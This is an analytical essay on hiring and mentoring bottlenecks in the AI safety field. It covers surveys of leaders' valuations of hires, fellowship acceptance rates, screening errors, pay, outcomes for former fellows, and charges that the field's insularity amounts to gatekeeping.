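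The Alignment Project came close to following one of Wentworth's recommendations by bringing in people who were already highly skilled. Its grantees include Eva Silverstein, a theoretical physicist at Stanford, who is working with Surya Ganguli on making the training of AI models more predictable. Wentworth would also like such people to form a community largely separate from the existing field, so that the field's habits don't draw them towards easier problems. The field's current mentors would then find it harder to help them, though he probably wouldn't consider that a great loss.

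### Telling a lack of problems from a lack of mentors

Either shortage could keep a newcomer from finding a place. Looking at what senior researchers, experienced outsiders and employers do can show which one is responsible.

| | Clear problems plentiful, mentors scarce | Mentors plentiful, clear problems scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Senior researchers | Have projects waiting but no time to supervise them | Have time to supervise but nothing suitable to assign |
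| Experienced researchers from other fields | Can start from a published list | Struggle almost as much as beginners |
| Employers | Want people to run experiments, and managers for them | Want people to define the problems |
| Effect of a new problem list | Helps people who need little supervision | Helps beginners as well |

Experimental work on current AI systems mostly fits the first column. AI companies have a backlog, employers ask for Iterators and managers, and UK AISI found 60 teams that could start from its agenda. AI strategy in 2017 fits the second column better, at least in Flynn's account, because even very able people could not find a way in. Research on the central problems of alignment also fits the second column if Soares and Wentworth are right.

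MATS selects mentors largely by how useful it expects their research to be, so its rejections are mixed evidence of a shortage of research problems. Some of the people it turned down may have been good supervisors who lacked a problem that MATS thought worth giving to a fellow. For them, a better agenda could create new places without any new mentors. But others may have had a good problem and been poor supervisors, and MATS has not said how many belonged to each group.

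The shortage of well-defined projects is also hard to separate from the shortage of mentors, because the same people can relieve both. Those who can turn a vague question into a clear project are often best able to supervise it, and writing research agendas leaves them less time for newcomers. *What are some bottlenecks in AI safety?* lists the lack of a shared set of concepts separately from the lack of mentoring time, but senior researchers would probably have to supply both the concepts and the time.

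A shortage of mentors and a shortage of research problems still need different remedies, and spending on one remedy when the field needs the other would achieve little. A research manager can take over some of a mentor's work but usually can't decide what a new field should study. Publishing an agenda can bring in an economist from Yale, but it doesn't provide a beginner with weekly feedback or a trusted reference.

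MATS could test how much clear problems help, because some of its mentors assign a topic while others work one out with their fellows. It could compare the hours each group of mentors spends per fellow and the ratings independent reviewers give the results. But mentors who assign topics may differ in other ways, and may choose easier problems. A better test would be to give randomly chosen mentors a set of written projects before the programme starts and see whether they can take on more fellows.

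## Testing whether the shortage is real

Employers in AI safety report that they can't find the people they need, yet they reject almost everyone who applies. This could be because suitable people are rare, but it could also be because employers pay too little, set their standards too high or often fail to recognise good candidates. Each of these problems has a different remedy.

### What leaders said a hire was worth

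Much of the early evidence for a shortage came from asking leaders of EA organisations to put a monetary value on their hires. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports a survey of 38 people, most of them at a leaders' meeting in Oakland. They estimated how much money would have made up for a typical recent hire being unavailable to anyone for three years. *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) reports the answers to a very similar question that 80,000 Hours put to 37 people the following summer. Between 23 and 27 people answered each part.

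| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Junior hire, median | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Junior hire, 10th to 90th percentile | $30,000 to $1 million | $60,000 to $3.2 million |
| Senior hire, median | $1 million | $3 million |
| Senior hire, 10th to 90th percentile | $500,000 to $19 million | $380,000 to $20 million |

80,000 Hours called the answers from the two years very similar, although the median for a senior hire had tripled. There were few answers and they varied widely, so a handful of different respondents could have changed the median a lot.

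Few of the organisations worked mainly on AI safety, but one question in 2018 was about that field. Eighteen people estimated how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add someone able to get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI, and their median estimate was $2.5 million. This figure is for someone who could already get such a job, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary applicant.

Commenters on the EA Forum wondered why organisations that valued staff so highly weren't hiring faster. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) offered four explanations for the high valuations. The leaders might be wrong, or their hires might be much better than the next candidates. The organisations might raise money so easily that extra funding was of little use to them. Or leaders might be including the cost of finding and training a replacement.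 Only the second explanation, a large gap between the people hired and the next candidates, would mean that suitable people were rare.

There are good reasons to suspect mistakes in the answers. 80,000 Hours had the impression that most people answered after a couple of minutes' thought. They could easily forget that losing a junior colleague frees some of a manager's time, though they could also forget that a junior may become a manager later. People were also asked in 2018 how long they would wait to get two good hires instead of one now. Three of the 24 who answered said six months, which implies they thought a hire today was worth four hires a year later.

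The cost of a search could also explain part of the figures. If a search takes a month of senior staff time, and the organisation values that month at $100,000, then anyone who has already come through a search is worth $100,000 more than an equally able stranger. (Both numbers are 80,000 Hours' illustrations.)

The leaders also chose the skills they would need more of over the next five years. In 2018, 23 of them chose government and policy experts for effective altruism as a whole, but only seven did so for their own organisation. 80,000 Hours wasn't sure whether the others were thinking of jobs in government or at organisations that did not yet exist. In either case, most of the leaders who reported this shortage had no such job to offer.

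When asked directly how constrained they were, leaders rated lack of talent 2.8 out of 4 and lack of money 1.5. In 2017, they had estimated that doubling their funding would let them do 28% more good, and that doubling their pool of applicants would let them do 49% more. But that pool was adjusted for quality, so a campaign that brought in twice as many applicants would not necessarily double it.

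A third survey, in 2019, used a better scale. According to *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* (agent18, 2020), the lowest score for lack of talent, 1 out of 5, meant that an organisation could hire many outstanding people if it had the money or the capacity to absorb them. An organisation with good applicants but no free managers should therefore have chosen 1. The average was about 3, which suggests that some leaders did lack candidates, if they read the scale carefully.

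Later surveys have not been much larger. For Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey*, 25 people at a meeting of effective altruism leaders answered questions about the value of different hires, and only seven people from other organisations returned a shorter version. These surveys are reasonable evidence that leaders thought good colleagues were hard to replace, but poor evidence that an organisation would hire one more applicant or pay more to attract one, because respondents did not have to do either.

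### What acceptance rates can show

Acceptance rates are at least based on real decisions. According to unpublished data that Zurek cites in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, which makes them more selective than Ivy League universities. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, seems to be less selective, with about 120 fellows from 2,200 applicants, or 5.5%. Zurek also reports that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows should finish in 2026.

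An acceptance rate is the share of applications that succeed, but one person may send several. If 2,250 places had an acceptance rate of 3%, programmes would have received 75,000 applications. If each person applied to five programmes, these would come from only 15,000 people, and 15% of them would get a place. If everyone then applied to ten programmes, the acceptance rate would fall to 1.5%, with the same number of people and places. People who hear that fellowships are very selective have good reason to apply to more, so rates can fall even when the field is no more crowded.

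The empty places that Zurek found in many fellowships are more informative than a low acceptance rate, because a programme with spare places isn't rejecting people for a general lack of space. Its staff must think that accepting the next applicant would be worse than leaving a place empty. They may be right, or their standard may be too high, or they may be unable to tell which of the remaining applicants are good. Some places may also be hard to fill because the mentor needs an unusual skill.

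*A naive analysis*, by agent18, looked at whether employers filled their posts. The Effective Altruism Foundation advertised for one researcher and one operations person in November 2018. It received 66 applications within two weeks, interviewed ten people, gave four of them trials and hired two. Peter Hurford, a co-founder of Rethink Charity, said it was turning down strong applicants it would have loved to hire. Applications to Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains founders of charities, rose from 140 to about 2,000 in a year, for 15 to 20 places. agent18 concluded that several organisations were not short of talent.

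This is good evidence that those employers could fill those posts. But agent18 chose the examples, and most of the jobs were outside AI safety. In feedback included below the essay, someone identified only as STM also pointed out that it mixed up different claims. Employers can have high rejection rates while leaders call themselves short of talent, so evidence for one isn't evidence against the other. agent18 accepted this and added a note that the essay had never settled on what "talent-constrained" meant.

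### How a crowded search can fail

An employer can have too many applications and still find nobody. Suppose 1,000 people apply for one job and ten of them are suitable. The employer reads the applications quickly, keeping 80% of the suitable people and 5% of the rest. That leaves 0.8 × 10 = 8 suitable people and 0.05 × 990 = 49.5 others, or about 58 people, of whom only 14% are suitable.

If the employer has time to interview only ten of the 58 and picks them at random, there is a 20% chance that none of them is suitable. If interviewers also miss a fifth of the suitable people they meet, about 29% of searches will end without a suitable hire. After such a search, the employer can truthfully say that it considered 1,000 people and found nobody, although ten of them could have done the job. Interviewing all 58 would help, but it would take 174 hours at three hours of staff time each, or more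 than four weeks of one person's work.

The next table keeps the same screen and changes who applies.

| Applicants | Suitable | Pass the screen | Share of these who are suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 58 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 88 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 125 | 64% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 108 | 7% |

The last row shows what happens when a broad appeal attracts another 1,000 people, none of them suitable. The employer has twice as many applications to read, and each interview is half as likely to find a suitable person. A stricter screen might pass only 1% of unsuitable applicants but also reject half of the suitable ones. About 15 of the original 1,000 people would then get through, five of them suitable. Interviews would be much more productive, but the other five suitable applicants would never get one.

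An employer with one job and ten suitable applicants must reject nine of them, however well it chooses, so a strong applicant can learn very little about their ability from a rejection. The field loses these people only if nobody else hires them. If three employers each missed 20% of suitable people, and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would miss fewer than 1% of them. But if all three look for the same thing, such as a reference from a researcher they know, they will tend to miss the same people.

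Zurek thinks fellowships lose promising people for quite random reasons. Even the best assessments of candidates correlate only moderately with later performance, and staff with thousands of applications can't spend long on each. Similar programmes can also select for different things, so someone who suits Astra, another research fellowship, may not suit MATS.

She suggests several low-effort ways to avoid losing people who narrowly miss a place. Rejection emails could list similar programmes that are open, and tell applicants who met the standard that they were rejected only for lack of room. Programmes could also share the names of strong candidates, with their permission, or let each other's near-misses go straight to an interview. These measures would help if selection errors are common, but if suitable people are rare, the programmes would mostly be referring the same unsuitable applicants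 to each other.

In 2014, when Muehlhauser ran MIRI, he gave himself and Nate Soares as examples of talent that is hard to recognise. Muehlhauser had joined with no executive experience. Soares had no research publications and had learned the relevant mathematics only a few months before MIRI hired him. Muehlhauser thought both of them were clearly good for MIRI. He also thought other good hires were probably available, but he didn't know how to recognise them.

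### Whether employers pay too little

Muehlhauser was replying to Vipul Naik (2014), in *On the concept of "talent-constrained" organizations*. Naik had asked why organisations that would give up large donations for an outstanding recruit didn't offer the money to the recruit. He considered five possible answers:

- The organisation would turn down extra money for the right person, but doesn't have that money to spend now.
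- There really are very few people who can do the job.
- Good candidates should be willing to work for low pay, because a demand for high pay suggests the wrong motives.
- Large differences in pay would upset other staff, or force the employer to pay everyone more.
- Employers or their donors have an irrational dislike of high salaries.

Naik thought the first of these was better described as a shortage of money. He was also unconvinced that suitable people were simply too rare, since people decide where to apply partly based on what an organisation pays. If it pays everyone modestly, someone who could earn much more elsewhere may never apply, and the employer will conclude that no such person exists.

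Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, said that in his experience the effect on other staff mattered most, followed by attitudes to high pay and then by a real lack of people. He said advertising a very high salary would cause trouble with staff and donors before anyone good had applied. Muehlhauser agreed with this order. He said he had repeatedly resisted higher salaries at MIRI, and that the board had twice been right to overrule him. He also worried that donors in effective altruism preferred staff to make sacrifices.

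The lack of people still mattered for MIRI's most specialised work. Muehlhauser knew of no outstanding mathematician who wanted to work on its research but required a high salary. If he had, he said, he would have asked donors for the money. This is some evidence that pay wasn't the obstacle, but Naik's argument applies here too, because a mathematician who saw MIRI's salaries might not have bothered to ask.

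Another commenter, gwern, thought employers were short of people they could reliably identify as talented. Offering higher pay doesn't help if an employer can't tell who should get it, and someone else pointed out that a salary of $300,000 might attract more impostors than one of $200,000. An employer could instead promise large raises to those who prove themselves, as law firms and consultancies do. This avoids paying the wrong people so much, but somebody still has to supervise and judge all the new hires until they have proved themselves or failed to.

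80,000 Hours later made the same point as Naik's fourth answer with its payroll example, in which raising everyone's pay to attract an eleventh employee cost $110,000 more than the old salary. For comparison, the medians in the 2018 survey, spread over three years, come to $150,000 a year for a junior hire and $1 million a year for a senior hire. Both are on top of salary, since an employer stops paying someone who leaves.

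Taken literally, these figures mean that raising everyone's pay would be worthwhile even if it brought in only one more equally good junior. Organisations were not doing this, so they may have been paying too little, their leaders may have overstated what staff were worth, or higher pay may not have attracted better people. Easy fundraising doesn't explain why they didn't raise pay, because an organisation with little other use for extra money loses little by spending it on salaries.

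There is some evidence that low pay keeps people away from nonprofits in general. In *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market*, Jon Behar (2019) quotes figures from a 2013 talk by Dan Pallotta. The median graduate of Stanford's business school earned $400,000 at 38, while the head of a hunger charity earned $84,000 on average, so few of those graduates would take the charity job. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent*, a post on a personal blog, gives a rough estimate that someone who moves from a large company to a small nonprofit may lose about half their salary, as well as any bonuses and shares. This would help to explain why employers find committed juniors more easily than committed people with experience, since juniors have less to give up.

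Higher pay might still make little difference for some jobs. People who want to work on AI safety for its own sake may apply whether the job pays 60% or 90% of the market rate, and those who don't care about it may not be useful at any salary. STM noted that someone who says there is a shortage of onions means a shortage at a certain price. A claim that researchers are scarce is likewise incomplete without the salary on offer. If an employer can't afford the salary that would attract them, its actual shortage is of money.

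This objection has become stronger as the field has gained money. Donors' limited means could explain low pay much better in 2014 than now, when one funder plans to give AI safety over $1 billion in a year. Still, higher pay would probably help more in hiring engineers and heads of operations, whom other industries train, than in hiring research leaders, who need years of experience in a field that was tiny a few years ago.

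### High standards and the cost of a weaker hire

An employer may reasonably reject capable people because of what it costs to supervise them. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with three candidates who would each take up 10% of a manager's time, a share the employer values at $100,000 a year. Their work would be worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000, so after subtracting the manager's time, they would add $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The best candidate's work is worth only 36% more than the second's, but the employer gains five times as much from hiring them.

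If the manager's time were worth $50,000 instead, the same three candidates would add $100,000, $60,000 and $50,000, and the best would add less than twice as much as the second. An employer with more managers could therefore reasonably accept people it now rejects, without changing its opinion of how good they are.

The calculation also assumes that the employer knows what each candidate will produce. 80,000 Hours cites claims that researchers' output varies as much as a hundredfold, but the variation is measured after they have done the work, and Open Philanthropy's 2018 trials showed how hard it is to judge people beforehand. If an employer can't predict much of the difference between two candidates, the one it ranks second may well turn out better, so leaving a post empty because only second-ranked people are available would often be a mistake.

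Strict hiring standards make more sense if bad hires do a lot of damage. A poor hire may take far more than 10% of a manager's time and discourage everyone else, so an unsure employer may prefer turning down several good people to hiring one bad one. Employers that can easily end a trial have less reason for such caution, so their standards are harder to defend if they still leave posts empty for a year.

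### Applicants and the calls to apply

Another possibility is that the shortage was real but the people who advertised it gave applicants the wrong idea of their chances. agent18 had read 80,000 Hours since 2017 and taken a year-long online course in data science, and was about to study statistics in order to apply for general research jobs. Then agent18 found forum posts in which employers said they had plenty of applicants. agent18's essay accuses 80,000 Hours of badly understating how competitive these jobs were. It also quotes the pseudonymous applicant who spent a year applying for such jobs without an offer and had formed much the same impression from the movement's advice.

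80,000 Hours warned from the beginning, in its 2017 survey report, that the jobs weren't for everyone, but it also said the results suggested "huge value in finding out" whether one might be a good fit. It repeated this advice in its 2018 report, though it also said it had little confidence in the answers. By May 2019, it was telling people not to rely on the figures at all in career decisions. It estimated that the 20 or so organisations had only 20 to 40 openings a year between them, fewer than a single large consulting firm.

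80,000 Hours still thought it could be worth applying, and knew of people who almost didn't apply because they thought they had no chance, and then got the job. The value of applying depends heavily on how good the next-best candidate is. If we take the 2018 median of $450,000 for a junior hire at face value, a 2% chance of getting the job is worth $9,000. For an application that takes 20 hours, that is an excellent return of $450 an hour.

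But most of this value disappears if the employer would otherwise hire someone almost as good. agent18 estimated that a junior researcher at GiveWell could be responsible for directing $2.4 million to good charities if nobody else could do the job, but only about $244,000 if the next candidate was 10% worse. The same tenfold reduction would lower the application's value to $45 an hour, before counting the employer's time. A call to apply is therefore good advice for someone with a rare skill, but often poor advice for someone competing with many similar applicants, who can't easily tell that their skills are common.

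Misleading calls would explain why so many people applied and felt let down, but not why employers left posts empty. But they could make both problems worse, as the example with 2,000 applicants shows. An advertisement that describes the work and the required experience would probably help applicants and employers more than another statement that the field badly needs people.

### What happened to former fellows

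If employers want more trained people, those who finish good fellowships should find work. According to Zurek, MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety. She also cites Chris Clay's summary of several other programmes, which gives a similar figure, though she and Clay both warn against relying on it. Zurek thinks the true average is unlikely to be much above 80% and may well be lower, especially for short or remote programmes.

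This is fairly strong evidence that the field was able to use MATS's earlier alumni, but much weaker evidence that MATS caused them to enter it. MATS selects people who are already close to being able to contribute, so many would probably have found safety work without it. If 80 of 100 fellows enter the field but 60 would have done so anyway, the programme has added 20 people. If only 30 would have done so anyway, it has added 50. The programme reports 80% in both cases. Zurek says that MATS's 2024 report points to a substantial effect, but MATS is judging its own programme.

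Even these 20 or 50 people may not make the field any larger. If a fellow gets a job that another suitable applicant would otherwise have got, the field gains only the difference in the quality of their work. When the number of jobs limits the field's size, a programme can place 80% of its fellows every year while the total number of researchers stays the same.

The figure also comes from a period with far fewer fellows. If 80% of the 2,000 to 2,500 people finishing in 2026 got AI safety jobs, employers would need 1,600 to 2,000 posts for them, more than the 1,100 people McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. Even if his count was too low, placing anywhere near 80% of this year's fellows would require extraordinary growth. Their careers will therefore be a much better test of whether employers are short of junior researchers than the careers of earlier alumni.

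### What employers and fellowships could measure

Employers could test whether the shortage is real by recording each vacancy's salary, how many people applied, how many met the standard, and how long the post stayed open. If posts stay open for months at competitive pay and almost nobody meets the standard, suitable people are scarce or the standard is too high. If employers fill posts quickly and several good candidates are left over, there are too few jobs. If good candidates are left over while the organisation still has work it can't do, it probably lacks managers or money.

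Several employers with similar vacancies could test the effect of pay by advertising a random half of them at a salary 30% higher. They would compare the number of suitable applicants, since a larger total might just mean more applications to read. The test would be most useful for operations and engineering jobs, where employers could attract people from other industries.

Errors in selection are hard to measure. In the example with 1,000 applicants, the first screen rejects about 942 people, only two of whom are suitable. If staff re-examined 50 of the rejected applications at random, they would probably find nobody suitable and wrongly conclude that the screen was nearly perfect. They would do better to have two people score the same applications separately. If the two choose largely different people for interview, much of the selection is luck. Staff could also interview some applicants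 just below the cut-off.

Fellowships are in the best position to find out what happens to the applicants they narrowly reject. They could compare the last applicants they accepted with the first ones they rejected, and see two years later who works on AI safety and what each has produced. If 70% of the accepted group and 65% of the rejected group work in the field, the fellowship made little difference to whether people entered it, though it may have made them better at the work. If the figures are 70% and 30%, the fellowship probably made a large difference, and more places could bring in more people, as long as the accepted applicants didn't just take jobs that the rejected ones would have got.

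One programme can't learn much from a single cohort. With 20 people in each group, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 30 percentage points, though with 200 it would rarely produce more than ten. Several fellowships would therefore have to combine their records, or one would have to follow applicants over many cohorts. Either approach would also require asking rejected applicants to stay in touch, and some of those who had left the field would probably not reply.

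## The charge that bottleneck talk excuses gatekeeping

Some applicants rejected by AI safety employers think the field causes its own shortages. If only people whom insiders already trust can supervise newcomers, vouch for them or approve their grants, a capable stranger can't become trusted until one of those few people finds time to get to know them. Employers can then truthfully say that trusted people are scarce, but their own rule causes part of the scarcity. Calling it a bottleneck makes the employers' choice look like a shortage of capable people.

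The earlier formula for mentor growth shows roughly how much this could matter. It multiplied the number of mentors every three years by 1 + kf + e, where kf, set at 0.6, stood for mentors the field trains itself and e for those who trained elsewhere. If e is 0.4, 100 mentors become 800 in nine years. If insiders trust nobody they haven't trained, e is zero and the 100 become only about 410, even though the number of capable people outside the field is the same in both cases. The real field is less closed than this, since MATS can't have trained most of its recent mentors.

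Some people who make this charge mean that insiders favour their friends and colleagues, some that the field shuts out other disciplines and countries, and others that it screens out anyone who disagrees about what AI safety is. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

### Jobs and grants for people already known

Employers admit that they rely on references from researchers they know. Hiring for generalist jobs seems to work similarly. In the 2026 interviews about operations and similar roles, all but one of the people who answered said or implied that personal connections were the usual way into them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen people for his team. He found it much easier to take someone he knew, because he would have to vet a stranger first.

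Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, an online publication about AI. A Transformer article gives METR, a non-profit that tests the most capable AI models, as an example of how closely tied the field's organisations are. METR has hired people from Coefficient, Longview and 80,000 Hours. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. People interviewed for the article thought researchers generally handled the resulting tensions in good faith.

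An applicant who fails to impress this circle may have few other places to go. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek estimates that Coefficient probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety. She adds that constraints on its public position stop it from funding some broad groups of projects. If Coefficient provides $60 million of every $100 million, and the projects it can't support deserve $10 million, the other funders would have to give those projects a quarter of their $40 million.

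Coefficient also advises dozens of other AI safety funders, according to Muehlhauser, so its opinion matters beyond its own grants. He lists its private information about grantees as one of its advantages. This information probably prevents some bad grants, but applicants can't correct mistakes in it because they never see it.

Still, Coefficient's large share of the money doesn't prove gatekeeping. If Coefficient halved its giving, its share would fall and no applicant would be better off. More funders with different constraints would help, as Zurek suggests, provided they didn't all defer to Coefficient.

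One commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* said that an employer isn't short of talent if it has even one qualified applicant but leaves a vital job open because that person lacks some subjective "fit". The commenter thought such employers were playing status games, and claimed without evidence that Coefficient had extended its deadline to make its acceptance rate look more impressive. Another commenter worried that "fit" often serves to justify arbitrary discrimination, which is hard to rule out when the employer doesn't define the word.

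### Other disciplines and other countries

In January 2023, about ten anonymous members of the effective altruism movement, most of whom worked on existential risk, published *Doing EA Better*. They argued that the movement's employers and funders often prefer "value-aligned" novices to outside experts. They said "value-aligned" ought to mean wanting to do as much good as possible, but in practice means accepting a whole package of views and habits, including utilitarian ethics, the moral priority of the distant future and attaching numerical probabilities to beliefs.

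The essay names disaster risk reduction, futures studies, and science and technology studies as relevant disciplines that the movement had almost entirely ignored. Its writers said they knew of many experts who had given up on the movement or avoided it from the start, so the movement's members never noticed the loss. Much of this rests on personal experience that readers can't check, and the essay is about effective altruism as a whole.

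A few accounts from AI safety itself fit the same pattern. One commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, who had worked in public health for more than 20 years, mostly in government, had heard from several people that former officials were too rigid for the field. The commenter replied that public health staff constantly have to make decisions with too little information. The 2026 interviews suggest that such misjudgements might happen because managers who have spent most of their careers in AI safety or effective altruism can find it hard to interpret experience from government or consulting. These managers may also mistake unfamiliarity with the field for a lack of concern about the problem.

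The argument over whether experienced fieldbuilders exist outside the field raises the same issue. The reader who cited the Sierra Club against Zurek thought the field might be happy with the people it already has. If so, the reader wrote, it should stop saying that there are no experienced fieldbuilders outside it.

In research, the separation from other disciplines is partly deliberate. The Alignment Forum, where many safety researchers post their work, admits only people who have earned the trust of existing members, and a professional job in alignment isn't enough. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, listed reasons researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in mainstream venues, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Transformer also reports complaints from language-processing researchers that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability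 reinvent existing methods because they ignore academic venues.

But universities have done some of the excluding too. Krueger says that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as very fringe. One reader of the Transformer article objected that most MATS fellows do publish at a major conference, and that MATS helps sponsor NeurIPS, one of the largest. The Alignment Project, which includes economists and physicists and drew applications from 42 countries, is further evidence that parts of the field are open to other disciplines.

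Geography is a clearer case. The field is concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. One of Zurek's readers complained that most fellowships and jobs are in the United States and Britain, and that the few open to applicants from anywhere are for technical people. Nobody seems to have published a count. Some of these limits come from outside the field, since a congressional office can't ignore citizenship rules and a fellowship can't issue visas. But a fellowship's founders choose where to hold it, usually near its mentors. Someone who can't travel there loses the chance to work with a known researcher and earn the reference that employers elsewhere want.

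### Policy grantmakers with little political experience

In 2025 the head of a Washington advocacy group complained that AI policy grantmakers knew too little about politics. He thought their teams had about four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate. He also looked up the careers of AI safety grantmakers at five large funders and found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. Longview employed a man who had made grants at the Carnegie Corporation for a decade, but he worked on nuclear security.

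He estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and he thought it needed the reverse. He argued that grantmakers with a research background find research easier to judge and may be friendly with researchers.

He wasn't neutral, because his group was closing after several of these funders had turned it down. In its rejection letter, Open Philanthropy also gave another reason for the scarcity of advocacy grants, one that would hold even if every grantmaker had worked as a lobbyist. It said that groups that lobby had to clear an especially high bar, because political sensitivities and less favourable tax treatment made donors' money for them scarce.

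Zurek took the complaint to a grantmaker in AI governance, who defended hiring young people. The grantmaker said that senior people in AI safety usually have other work that would suffer too much if they left it. Few candidates have all the qualities the job requires, so a funder often has to choose between someone inexperienced who shares its aims and someone experienced from outside the community. The outsiders haven't always turned out well. The grantmaker usually prefers to hire someone young and let them learn on the job, because initiative and commitment to the aims don't depend on experience.

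The grantmaker also thought advocacy experience was worth less than people assume. Advocates rarely find out which of their actions changed a policy, or whether the policy made a catastrophe less likely, and they often disagree strongly about what works.

Zurek notes that this grantmaker had also started young. The argument about feedback also applies to grantmakers, who are further from the work and presumably learn even less about what succeeded. Advocates do learn some things reliably, such as how a bill gets through a committee and whose support it needs. The argument about shared aims is stronger, but it applies to individual hires. A team of ten could include two former lobbyists and have the other eight check whether the lobbyists' proposals address the right problem.

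### Disagreement about what AI safety is

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, treats the field as a community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues examined its web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions, and argued that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. They describe an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads the books and forums its members discuss, and takes a job at an AI company. The student then realises that the same community increasingly shapes what companies, academics, the media and governments think about AI.

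A process like this could produce agreement without anyone rejecting a critic, because people who dislike the reading list would stop coming. But to show that the field screens out dissent, researchers would have to study the people who left or failed to get in. Ahmed and colleagues described the AI safety community and deliberately did not explore the parallel AI ethics community in depth.

Who counts as an outsider depends on how AI safety is defined. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, start from the idea that a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. On that definition, someone who stops a hiring program from discriminating against women works on AI safety. They argue that safety researchers and organisations talk about the field in ways that are in tension with this definition.

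A funder can reasonably choose to spend its money on preventing catastrophes, just as a cancer charity can turn down heart research, and this isn't censorship. But such a funder should say precisely what kind of people it lacks, because many people study AI's harms without working on catastrophes. Some of them might have useful skills, such as testing a system for behaviour its makers didn't intend.

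*Doing EA Better* makes the most direct allegation of screening. It says that effective altruism welcomes small technical corrections but resists criticism of its basic assumptions or leading figures. Its writers stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers and future grants. The essay also says that several senior figures tried to stop Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp from publishing a paper critical of how effective altruists approach existential risk, largely because they feared offending powerful funders.

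The essay doesn't say that a funder asked anyone to do this. When one funder supplies most of the money, people may censor themselves even if the funder sincerely welcomes criticism, as the writers believed the main funders did. Such screening is hard to detect because withheld criticism leaves no rejected application.

A reader of *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, a separately posted part of the essay, replied that no movement would enthusiastically fund critics who called it morally corrupt. The reader thought anticapitalist critics had failed to persuade people because their arguments were bad. This is a fair point about hostile critics, but it applies less well to Cremer and Kemp, who worked on the same problem as the people they criticised.

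AI safety also has plenty of open disagreement. Soares and Wentworth have said that most of their colleagues are working on the wrong things. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a series of interviews with 17 experts, found more disagreement than outsiders would infer. Coefficient is the main funder of the publication that criticised the field's insularity. But these examples don't show how the field treats a junior applicant who doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe at all. Such a person would probably struggle to get hired, though many employers would see screening for this belief as a sensible test of motivation.

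### What employers and funders say in reply

Employers mainly answer that a poor hire or grant uses up senior people's scarce time. Some projects can also do harm, such as by spreading dangerous information or giving politicians a bad first impression of the field. An applicant whose good project is rejected can apply elsewhere, but a funder can't easily undo the damage from a bad project it has funded.

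Motivation matters because, as Todd argued in 2015, progress in safety research is hard to check. A researcher who doesn't care about the real problem may drift towards whatever is easiest to publish. This is a good reason to look for people's concern about the risks if they will choose their own research problems. It is much less relevant to an accountant, and it doesn't require anyone to be a utilitarian. Some of the people interviewed in 2026 thought that willingness to accept the field's low pay was already reasonable evidence of motivation.

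Employers also say references predict performance better than credentials do. Their evidence is mostly their own impressions, since they rarely see how the people they rejected would have done.

Suppose they are right, and that 90% of people with a trusted reference succeed, compared with 60% of strangers who do well on a work test. Let a success be worth 1 and a failure cost 1, including the senior time it wastes. The expected values are then

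trusted reference: 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8
work test only: 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

The employer should choose the person with the reference. But if no such person applies, hiring the stranger is still better than leaving the post empty, unless a failure would do more than 1.5 times as much harm as a success would do good. So the quality of references is a good reason to prefer known people, but not always to leave a job open.

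Hiring a stranger may benefit the field even when the employer can expect to lose by it. Suppose the stranger has a 60% chance of succeeding, and a success is worth 1 to the employer and a failure is worth −2. The employer's expected value is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. But a success also gives other employers a candidate with a reference they trust. If that is worth 0.5 to them, the field's expected gain is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Each employer would prefer somebody else to make the first hire, so perhaps nobody does. A field can become closed to newcomers in this way without any snobbery, and a funder could help by paying part of a newcomer's first salary.

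This is the most convincing form of the gatekeeping charge. It relies on a preference for known people that employers admit to and mostly have good reasons for. Geographic exclusion is also well supported, though some of it follows from the same preference. The evidence that the field shuts out other disciplines is mixed, because practice varies so much between organisations. The evidence that it screens out dissent is the weakest, although such screening would also be the hardest to see.

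The shortage is still real, because mentors have limited time no matter who chose them. But if caution about strangers causes part of the shortage, employers can reduce that part by changing how they select people, without waiting years for more mentors to finish training.

### What more open selection would involve

Critics have often been vague about remedies. *Moving Toward More Concrete Proposals for Reform* (2023) makes this complaint about calls to change effective altruism's governance and transparency, and suggests modest funding for people to work out detailed proposals.

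The head of the advocacy group had a detailed proposal, based on his five years of running grant rounds for homelessness services. Applicants knew in advance how many points each result was worth. A rehousing programme could earn up to three points for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to eight for providing as many apartments as it had promised. Everyone could see the scores afterwards. Open Philanthropy published a list of considerations for its AI governance grants, but it judged applications as a whole, and he couldn't tell from his rejection letter how it had weighed those considerations.

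A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told the advocate that no fund that works well has formal criteria. Another grantmaker worried that advocacy groups would chase points, for example by holding hundreds of useless meetings with congressional staff. The advocate proposed scoring the quality of meetings too, and letting grantmakers overrule a score if they wrote down why. A points system seems suitable for deciding whether to renew the grant of a training programme with a record of results. It would work badly for a new line of theoretical research, but even there a funder could tell applicants which consideration had counted against them.

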